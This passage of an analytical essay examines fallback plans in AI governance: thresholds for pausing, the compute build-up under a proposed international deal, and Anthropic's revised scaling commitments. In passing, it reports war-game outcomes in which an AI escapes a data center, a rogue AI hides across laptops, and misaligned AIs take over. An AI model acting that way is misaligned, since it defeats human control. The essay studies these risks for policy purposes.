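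Some of the filed responses might be discouraging, but it would still be better to learn about them before a crisis. Mengesha points to an Anthropic provision that allows the company to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is the kind of open, conditional rule that a registry would collect, but it lets the company be less careful when a rival is careless.

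### Why people carry on anyway

A clear signal to abandon a plan doesn't help if the people who receive it are too invested in the plan to act on it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In the best-known experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw gave 240 business students a case in which one of a company's two divisions would get $10 million for research. Some students chose the division themselves, and others were told that a previous executive had chosen it. They all learned how that division had done since, and then split another $20 million between the two. Students gave the most to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly.

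Later results are mixed. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) looked for the effect in marketing decisions and found little evidence of it across seven comparisons involving 365 people. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled decades of research and found that people tend to commit more when they were responsible for the original decision. The effect is probably real but unreliable. Students with imaginary money are also in a very different position from a chief executive with a billion-dollar training run.

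Someone who escalates their commitment to a plan is adding their own embarrassment to F in the threshold. The world doesn't bear that embarrassment, so it shouldn't affect the decision. This bias is hard to remove once a plan is under way. It is easier to avoid if planners write down the threshold, and the evidence that would count, before anyone has a record to defend. For Anthropic's bumpers, a limit on retries would serve as that written threshold.

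Carrying on after bad news isn't always a sign of bias. Difficult projects have setbacks, and the people closest to the work may have good reasons for confidence that an outsider can't see. A threshold helps here too, because those people can explain why they think q is still below it.

### Who should decide?

Staw's result suggests that the person who chose a plan shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has failed. At OpenAI, for example, the managers who can overrule the safety advisers may well be the ones who approved the project.

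Outside reviewers have less stake in a plan, but so far they have had little power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and because of the veto, the public might never have heard about a review that recommended stopping. METR expects its later reviews to have different terms.

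Outsiders are also slower, which matters when the warning time is short. One solution is to make it easier to pause than to resume. Several people, including at least one from outside the company, could each have the power to order a short pause, and the company could resume only when most of them agreed. Suppose three people judge the evidence independently, and each is as accurate as the weak test above. At least one of them would order a pause in 97% of cases where the plan was failing. If none did, the chance that the plan was failing would be about 0.9%, well below the 5% threshold. They would also pause a sound plan 27% of the time. That rate is acceptable for a pause of a few days but far too high for a permanent halt.

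In practice, the three people would not be fully independent, especially if they all read the same test results. It would be better to give them different evidence, such as internal monitoring for one and reports from outside the company for another.

### Can fixed triggers last?

A threshold set in advance can become outdated. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra came close to one of its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of the company's thresholds since its previous report, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. These changes may well be improvements, since the companies knew less about the models when they wrote the old thresholds. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a bad threshold or moving one that its next model was about to cross.

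People can also game a fixed trigger without changing it. A company could train a model on material that resembles the tests, or test an early version and then keep training it. If false alarms are common, managers will have a defensible reason to relax the standard. OpenAI has suggested that developers judge when a model reaches a shared threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Perplexity would probably be harder to game than a test of good behavior, but it measures capability, so developers could use it only to decide when stronger safeguards are needed.

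*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* defends some flexibility because nobody can write detailed rules for every contingency. But it also finds that major governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, allow for revision without specifying what information would prompt it. A company could keep some flexibility without inviting much suspicion of cheating if its rules let it tighten a threshold at any time but loosen one only for models it hadn't started training. It would also have to publish the old number beside the new one. The company could still repeal the whole rule, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

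## When a plan fails, does it fail gradually or all at once?

How much time people have to switch to a fallback depends partly on how the primary plan fails. If it degrades gracefully, people lose protection step by step and have time to react, but in a cliff-edge failure they lose it all at once, or end up worse off than if nobody had tried the plan.

A river levee can fail gradually or all at once. If the river rises over a plain earth levee, the water running down the far side can wash the bank away within hours. Engineers can build one stretch lower than the rest and armor it with concrete, so that the river spills over there first and people have time to leave. But even a good levee can make a flood more damaging, because people who trust it build houses behind it, and those houses flood when it breaks.

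In July 2026, Tom Davidson made a similar criticism of AI 2040 in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The tinder is the computing power that companies would accumulate while the deal held. If the deal then collapsed, the intelligence explosion it had prevented would happen much faster.

### What builds up during the pause

Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets companies keep building data centers. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own figures, in which the world's compute grows about fivefold a year at first and more slowly from 2034. Compute is then about 100 times larger by the start of 2033, and another 100 times larger by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold rise in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

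If s is the speed-up from each tenfold rise and n is the number of tenfold rises, then

length of the explosion after a collapse = original length ÷ sⁿ

By 2033 there have been two tenfold rises, so the explosion is 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 there have been four, which makes it 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

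Daniel Kokotajlo gave a lower estimate to Lawfare, a legal publication, in August. He guessed that ten times the compute would make progress about three times faster, and 100 times the compute about ten times faster. The table applies both estimates to a one-year explosion.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
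| About 3 | 5 weeks | 4 days |

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that extra compute can't shorten every step. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result will still need a week, however many chips researchers own. Suppose 5% of the original year, about 18 days, is waiting of this kind. Even with the higher speed-up, the explosion would then take about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. The 14-hour figure is therefore probably too short, but the explosion would still take weeks instead of a year.

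Unused algorithms would build up too. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and the governments in the deal decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones almost immediately. A commenter on the AI Futures Project launch post pointed out that a breakthrough in algorithms would also matter more under the plan, because developers would have much more compute to run it on.

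Meanwhile, more and more companies and countries would have enough compute and software to start a fast intelligence explosion. Davidson fears that this would make the pause unstable. If any of a dozen projects could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, each would have a reason to go first.

### The intended remedy

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, which Davidson had raised when commenting on a draft. Its answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let each side destroy the data centers the other has built since the deal began.

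The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would use both methods, because someone might hack the chips, whereas a building's location is hard to fake. He expects the owners of a data center would wreck their own chips rather than let the enemy capture them.

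Each country would keep some compute in "cold storage", where its rival couldn't destroy it. These reserves would equal the compute the country had before the deal. If everything worked, a collapse of the deal would leave the world with roughly the compute it had in 2030, plus several years of safety research.

Kokotajlo described the arrangement to Lawfare as a fail-safe, and said that Plan A could go ahead without it at greater risk. If a deal broke down without it, frightened governments might fire missiles at data centers on each other's home soil, which could start a world war. The arrangement resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect between rivals, except that the rivals would agree in advance to make the targets easy to hit.

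Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doesn't think Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if they were put there because Canada is an easy target for the United States. In response, Kokotajlo suggests finding another country that wants the money and influence.

### Would anyone destroy the data centers in time?

Davidson's first objection is that detection could be too slow. Suppose a government needs three days to be sure its rival has started an explosion, four to decide what to do, and one to destroy the data centers. On both estimates in the table, eight days would be fast enough in 2033 but too slow in 2040. A cheating country could also copy its models and discoveries to another site just before it lost its data centers, and start the next race ahead.

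Kokotajlo replies that research under Plan A would be public. Logs from the training data centers would appear online as the work happened, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous project much sooner than an inspector who visits once a month. This is a good answer to the worry that a company will break the rules openly. Davidson is more worried about a government that first corrupts the monitoring equipment, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses. He suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse such work, but admits this is tricky, because people who want to strengthen the equipment have to study the same weaknesses.

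Destroying the data centers could also take too long. A country planning to cheat could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and prepare to fly in troops to defend its data centers. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from the region where its data centers are, but a third power would still be a problem. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centers within America's reach and others within China's. The United States would then depend on China to stop a European intelligence explosion, and China and Europe could even start one together. Kokotajlo thinks it "very plausible" that negotiations over who can destroy what would fail.

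Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy a cheater's data centers would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects an attack to bring retaliation, but here the same expectation protects the cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race.

China would also fall further behind if it carried out the destruction. In AI 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%. Of the reserves in cold storage, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

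Destroying the data centers wouldn't be enough, either. The cheater could quickly rebuild them unless its rival also destroyed its chip factories and the robots that could rebuild those factories. By then, the data centers, factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying that much of a country's economy.

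Kokotajlo accepts that the economic damage would be huge and thinks it should be, because countries would threaten destruction over tariffs if it did little harm. He expects governments to accept that damage only to stop something they fear even more, and to handle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He also described a case in which they don't act. Under a new president who strongly favors AI, some American companies say they can now see a safe way to build superintelligence, and other countries have doubts but aren't frightened enough to wreck their economies. Kokotajlo still prefers that outcome to the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem, and the danger would have to look fairly small for nobody to act.

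This reply is reasonable about the costs, but it relies on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo's own main worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes this standoff in detail without saying how the parties would make decisions. The remedy also gets weaker with time. As AI becomes a larger part of the economy, destruction costs more, so governments will demand stronger evidence before ordering it, while growth in compute leaves them less time to gather that evidence.

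One possible fix Davidson offers is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for a person to approve. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would add up to about 7% between 2033 and 2040. The fix would also require people to trust AIs with an enormous decision during a pause meant to find out whether AIs deserve that trust.

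Davidson also worries about who would win if Plan A collapsed. China is well behind the United States today, but under Plan A it would gain access to the best algorithms and catch up on most of the compute. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would have a much better chance of dominating the world, which he thinks could end in a single global dictatorship. He doesn't consider this decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this risk.

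### Limiting hardware instead

The obvious alternative reverses the two restrictions. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories but let developers improve their software slowly.

If this deal collapsed, the racers would have to build their data centers before using them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time developers need to plan and build it. Robots might shorten that, but not to two weeks. As an invented example, suppose developers had slowly covered half the distance to superintelligence by 2033. With no extra compute, the other half would take about six months, compared with 15 days for the whole distance under Plan A. Six months is still frightening, but a government could notice, argue and act in that time.

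Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it. He still has several reasons to prefer Plan A:

- People can destroy a data center, but they can't uninvent an algorithm.
- Bigger versions of familiar models are probably only slightly riskier, whereas new designs could defeat the methods that people use to align and control AIs.
- Spare compute pays for safety. If the best alignment method is ten times less efficient, growing compute would make up for that in a year or two.
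- New data centers would help produce the economic growth that Plan A promises.

Davidson agrees that larger models are probably safer than cleverer ones. Developers can keep using models that reason in readable text if they have plenty of compute, but may turn to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read, if they don't. He replies that somebody will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and that less capable AIs with readable reasoning could help.

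Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson would respond with better security and with algorithms that work well only on very large or specialized systems. One Forethought reader objected that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern. Inspectors can count chips, but American and Chinese officials might never agree on which research is safe.

Davidson isn't sure which route is safer overall, but he leans toward limiting hardware first because it keeps more options open. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors can catch violations quickly, or whether governments would really destroy their data centers. If governments start by limiting hardware and find that neuralese is too dangerous, they can allow more data centers, though these will take time to build. If they start with Plan A and find that the destruction wouldn't work, they will have to persuade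 companies to tear down enormously valuable data centers and factories in peacetime.

Kokotajlo's point about algorithms weakens this argument, since developers who take the software route can't fully reverse it either. But Plan A also lets researchers invent and publish new algorithms, though probably fewer of them, so a collapse would release both the algorithms and the compute. On balance, the option-value argument seems right for the first few years, while people find out how well the verification works.

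Governments could also allow compute to grow tenfold by 2033 instead of 100-fold. After a collapse, an explosion that would have taken a year without that growth would then take about 73 days, compared with 15 days under Plan A on the same estimate. Developers would still have ten times the compute for safety research.

### How a halt, a company slowdown and a race would break down

Less compute would build up during an indefinite halt if it also stopped companies from making AI chips. If they kept making chips for other uses, compute would build up much as it does under Plan A. Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that chips and algorithms may also improve until someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware. Inspectors could then no longer find every such project, and a halt that had looked stable for years could fail quickly.

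Alexander cites mixed precedents for how long agreements last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI halt ended after a few years, the race would resume with little new safety research completed.

Something like this happened in about two of the AI Futures Project's war games. Governments restricted compute so severely that researchers made little progress on alignment, and they didn't make research transparent. A few years later, a new administration lifted the limits, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. The games show what informed players find plausible, but they don't measure how often this would happen.

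A slowdown by one company would fail more gradually. Its competitors would catch up over months, and its leaders could see the gap closing. If they abandoned the slowdown, the race would continue as it would have without it, but with a few more months of safety work done. Little would be lost, partly because the slowdown never gave much protection. But if the company's methods for controlling its AIs failed during those months, that failure could still be sudden.

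A race has no agreement to break, so a sudden failure would have a technical cause. If the AIs turn out to be misaligned, nobody has set aside time to respond. Kokotajlo's group has run roughly 100 war games, mostly about racing. In many of them, leaders let the situation get out of hand and then abruptly reversed course, often after an AI escaped from a data center. They cooperated to shut AI down, but usually too late.

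Three or four games ended less decisively because the players ran out of time. In these games, governments had shut down most data centers, but one or both superpowers were still running small secret projects, and a rogue AI was moving between laptops to avoid capture.

### Who should worry about the build-up

Davidson acknowledges that this criticism matters little to people who think the default path is almost certainly fatal. If an intelligence explosion already has a 99% chance of causing human extinction, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse.

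It matters much more to someone who thinks the default risk is only 10% because compute shortages would prevent a software-driven explosion. By the time a deal collapsed, Plan A would have removed those shortages.

The chance of collapse that a planner should accept depends on three risks:

acceptable chance of collapse = (default risk − risk if the deal holds) ÷ (risk after a collapse − risk if the deal holds)

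Here, "collapse" refers only to cases where nobody destroys the extra compute. The second row below uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of a 45% risk of misaligned takeover in a race, and the other risks are invented.

| Default risk | Risk if the deal holds | Risk after a collapse | Acceptable chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 45% | 15% | 80% | 46% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 11% |

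Eli Lifland estimates a 35 to 40% chance that a deal would dissolve or be badly impaired within five years. This is a useful comparison, although some of those failures would be partial, and in others the rivals might destroy the compute as planned. The planner in the first row can ignore the problem. The planner in the second has little room for error because Plan A has to last about ten years. The planner in the third should reject Plan A unless it limits hardware.

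However, these comparisons assume that without Plan A the explosion would come early, before companies had built so much compute. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doesn't think an explosion is approaching, but thinks today's AI boom is already paying for the chips that would make a later one more dangerous. If that reader is right, much of the build-up will happen with or without a deal, and limiting hardware would be worthwhile even if governments never adopt Plan A.

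## Does keeping options open weaken a commitment?

Most fallbacks leave people free to change course, and that freedom weakens their commitments. A promise changes what others do only if they expect the promiser to keep it. If an AI company says it will pause at a certain level of danger but keeps the right to reconsider, its rivals have little reason to slow down with it.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up options can help. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has to believe it will fight. Schelling also pointed out that companies' legal "right" to be sued lets them make promises that others will rely on. Mutually assured compute destruction would bind rivals physically, by putting each one's new data centers where the other could destroy them.

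Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning planner can have trouble making believable promises. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it won't build levees there. People expect that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. Economists call the government's original plan time-inconsistent because it stops being the best plan when the time comes to carry it out, even if nobody has learned anything new.

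### A promise with a way out

Suppose two AI developers, a leader and a rival, can each hold back or race. The rival chooses first, and the leader sees that choice before making its own. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the rival's, in invented units.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The leader gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival can work this out, so it races too, and both get 1. If the leader could bind itself to hold back, the rival would also hold back, because it would get 3 instead of the 2 it would get by racing, and the leader would get 3 as well.

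Now suppose the leader adds an escape clause that lets it race if it decides circumstances have changed. Once the rival has held back, the leader can get 4 instead of 3 by using the clause. The rival expects this and races, so both get 1 again and lose the whole gain from the promise, even if the leader meant the clause only for emergencies.

A clause that lets the leader race only if the rival does is much better. The rival then gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it holds back. The leader also avoids getting 0 if the rival makes a mistake. This kind of hedge strengthens the promise, because the leader can't use it unless the rival races first.

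A promise can work even if it might be broken. Let k be the chance that the leader keeps its promise. If the promise is unconditional, the rival gets an average of 3k by holding back and 2k + (1 − k) by racing, so it holds back when k is above 1/2. If the promise is conditional, the rival always gets 1 by racing, so it holds back when k is above only 1/3.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, is the best-documented promise of this kind in AI. It is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from the company's models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not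 to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic hoped the pledge would make its own staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching models, and would encourage other companies to make similar pledges. It also hoped that reaching a danger threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act.

Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how it widened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to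 acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In the game, a clause that depends on a rival's behavior does little harm. Anthropic's freedom to rewrite the policy whenever it liked was the bigger weakness. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards (ASL-3), it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good, such as its finding that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests.

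### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans include keeping at least its existing ASL-3 protections, publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and grading itself on a public list of safety goals. The recommendations include security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

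Its main reason is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds hadn't worked as hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies could finish. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for asking anyone else to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and a RAND report described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought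 this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

An appendix keeps two conditional promises to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic originally defined as ones that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
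- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them.

Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the number of rivals grows. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of being careful enough, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either promise applies.

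Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. When nobody can tell what competitors are doing, the default no longer favors caution.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it clarified that it might still pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

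Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) revised the threshold for automated AI research. The main test is now whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it by as much.

Anthropic may now have reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.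 The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

The same threshold defines "highly capable", so the appendix could soon apply if one of its conditions about competitors holds. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

### Are the company's promises worth less now?

Mowshowitz thinks keeping options open does weaken a commitment. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change to its pledge before it had to break it, but argues that people had relied on the pledge and that future coordination will be harder. He now reads the company's commitments as statements of intent.

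Much of the anger is about how Anthropic's staff had described the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh believes the company also used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that he and others made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. But he disputes the point about regulation, because he saw the pledge as a trial run for rules that governments could later adopt.

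Hardly anyone in this argument wants Anthropic to pause only because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but would still hold the company accountable for having made the promise. This is reasonable, because if companies could drop promises without consequence whenever they had a good reason, outsiders could place little trust in those promises, since they can rarely check the reason.

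The game shows how much one revision might matter. Suppose a rival thinks a company is 70% likely to be faithful and 30% likely to be opportunistic. A faithful company breaks a promise only for good reasons, which come up 30% of the time, while an opportunistic one breaks it 90% of the time. The promise then has a 52% chance of holding (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), just enough for the rival to hold back. After one broken promise, the chance that the company is faithful falls to 44%, and its next promise has a 36% chance of holding. An unconditional promise would no longer persuade the rival to hold back, but a conditional one still would, because it needs only a 33% chance of holding.

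Williams and Freund were negative about the new policy at first but grew more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even if that was false. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the pledge openly. They also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

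But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

The softer goals have had some success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. The system is useful, but finishing it doesn't show whether Anthropic would meet a goal that required it to fall behind. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for a long time at a significant cost. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused general releases of new advanced models in November. This may turn out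 to be such a case.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional promises have worked in arms control, though imperfectly. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy hadn't accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its new battleships. Britain couldn't wait for the deadline and had already ordered 14-inch guns, so the clause protected only the United States.

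That condition was a signature by a certain date, which anyone could check. A condition like "strong evidence" that competitors are careful is much harder to check, so two honest companies could disagree about whether they were bound. Each might also wait for the other to go first.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, avoided such a standoff. It took effect only once at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. AI developers could similarly agree to limits that take effect once companies with, say, 80% of frontier compute have signed. A small holdout then couldn't block the agreement, though it could still be dangerous if it were reckless.

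The evidence from AI is weaker. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version, so companies do copy one another. But a company gives up far less by publishing a policy than by delaying a model, and there seems to be no public case of a company delaying a model because it had promised to match a rival.

### Escape clauses with a price

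Another option is an escape clause that carries a penalty. In the game, suppose the leader loses 2 points if it races after the rival has held back. In normal times the leader would get 4 − 2 = 2 by racing and 3 by keeping its promise, so it would keep the promise. If an emergency made racing worth 9, the leader would get 7 by racing and would use the clause. The penalty has to be larger than the usual gain from breaking the promise but smaller than the gain in a real emergency.

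World trade rules have a clause like this. A country can temporarily raise tariffs to protect an industry from a surge of imports, but its trading partners may eventually retaliate. The United States raised steel tariffs under this clause in 2002. President Bush lifted them in December 2003, after the World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules and the European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports. The threat of retaliation worked, but the tariffs had been in place for almost two years by then.

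Under the gold standard, a country that broke its commitment to gold mainly damaged its reputation. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued in the 1990s that investors tolerated wartime suspensions of gold payments because they expected countries to resume payments at the old rate afterwards. Britain, for example, suspended payments in 1797 and resumed them in 1821. But protecting a reputation can also do harm. When Britain returned to gold at its prewar rate in 1925, the overvalued pound hurt its exporters, and it left gold again in 1931.

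Anthropic's current policy makes backing out of a commitment slightly harder. If the company judges that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because competitors are creating similar risks, it has to publish its analysis of those competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Williams and Freund doubt that publishing such a report would provoke as strong a reaction as breaking a pledge to pause. Mengesha proposes a forfeitable bond, which would set a clearer penalty for backing out.

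### Giving the decision to someone else

Governments solved part of Kydland and Prescott's problem by giving control of interest rates to independent central banks, whose officials don't have to win elections. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no measurable loss of growth or employment. This doesn't prove independence was the cause, since countries that strongly dislike inflation may be more likely to create independent banks.

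A central bank's independence can also leave the government room to act in emergencies. New Zealand's 1989 central banking law let the government override the bank's inflation goal, but only by a published order that lasted up to a year, so voters could see when it did.

The chief executive and another company officer make the final decision on most of Anthropic's risk reports and what follows from them. Nobody outside the company has comparable power over its models. The trust can request a review, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a unilateral commitment to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators should at least make it harder to hide a broken promise, although their access doesn't give them a veto.

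Outsiders would also find AI risk harder to judge than inflation, which statisticians measure every month. Even with extensive private data, METR could conclude only that it was plausible Anthropic had crossed its threshold. An outside body with the power to stop a model would need a rule for such uncertain cases.

### Making promises into law

A law can bind Anthropic and its rivals at the same time, which removes the company's main reason for dropping its pledge. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI improves itself. He still opposes stopping AI development, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This resembles the 2023 pledge, except that the only trigger is the company's own belief.

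Existing laws mostly require companies to be open about their plans. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises partly enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with such laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is weaker than the company's main policy and has no binding provisions on models used internally. Amodei defended both the framework and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility.

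Lawmakers could require minimum safeguards instead of enforcing whatever each company chooses to promise. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation, since its own reasoning implies that companies can't solve the problem alone. But a national law wouldn't bind foreign developers, and a later government could repeal it.

Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by delaying new ones for two years. Two years is too long for AI, but six months might not be. Anthropic can now publish a looser policy on the day it takes effect. If a law required six months' notice before a company loosened its safeguards, Anthropic could still correct a bad threshold, but it would have less to gain from changing one just before a launch.

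## Does publishing a fallback make the main plan less likely to succeed?

A fallback can hurt the primary plan before anyone uses it, because people may change their behavior once they learn it exists. Moral hazard means people take more risk because a backup would limit the damage. Signaling means rivals or the public infer something from the fallback about its authors' intentions or confidence. Normalization means people come to accept a poor plan as they get used to it.

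### How much carelessness would cancel the benefit?

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. The owner of an insured house has less reason to replace old wiring, because the insurer will pay for most of the damage from a fire. Similarly, a developer that can shut its models down within seconds might spend less on making sure they are aligned.

The formula for a single fallback shows how large this effect would have to be. Let c stand for coverage (d × r), and suppose the fallback makes people careless and lowers p, the primary plan's chance of working, by an amount m. Having the fallback then does more harm than good if

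m > (1 − p) × c ÷ (1 − c)

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, as in the earlier illustration, carelessness would have to cut the primary plan's chance of success from 60% to below 50% for the fallback to do net harm. If p is only 0.2, carelessness would have to cut that chance to zero just to cancel the fallback's benefit. But if p is 0.6 and the fallback would work only 5% of the time, a drop of a little over two points in the primary plan's chance is enough to make the fallback harmful. So the fallbacks to worry about are the ones that reassure people but probably wouldn't work.

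### The evidence from solar geoengineering

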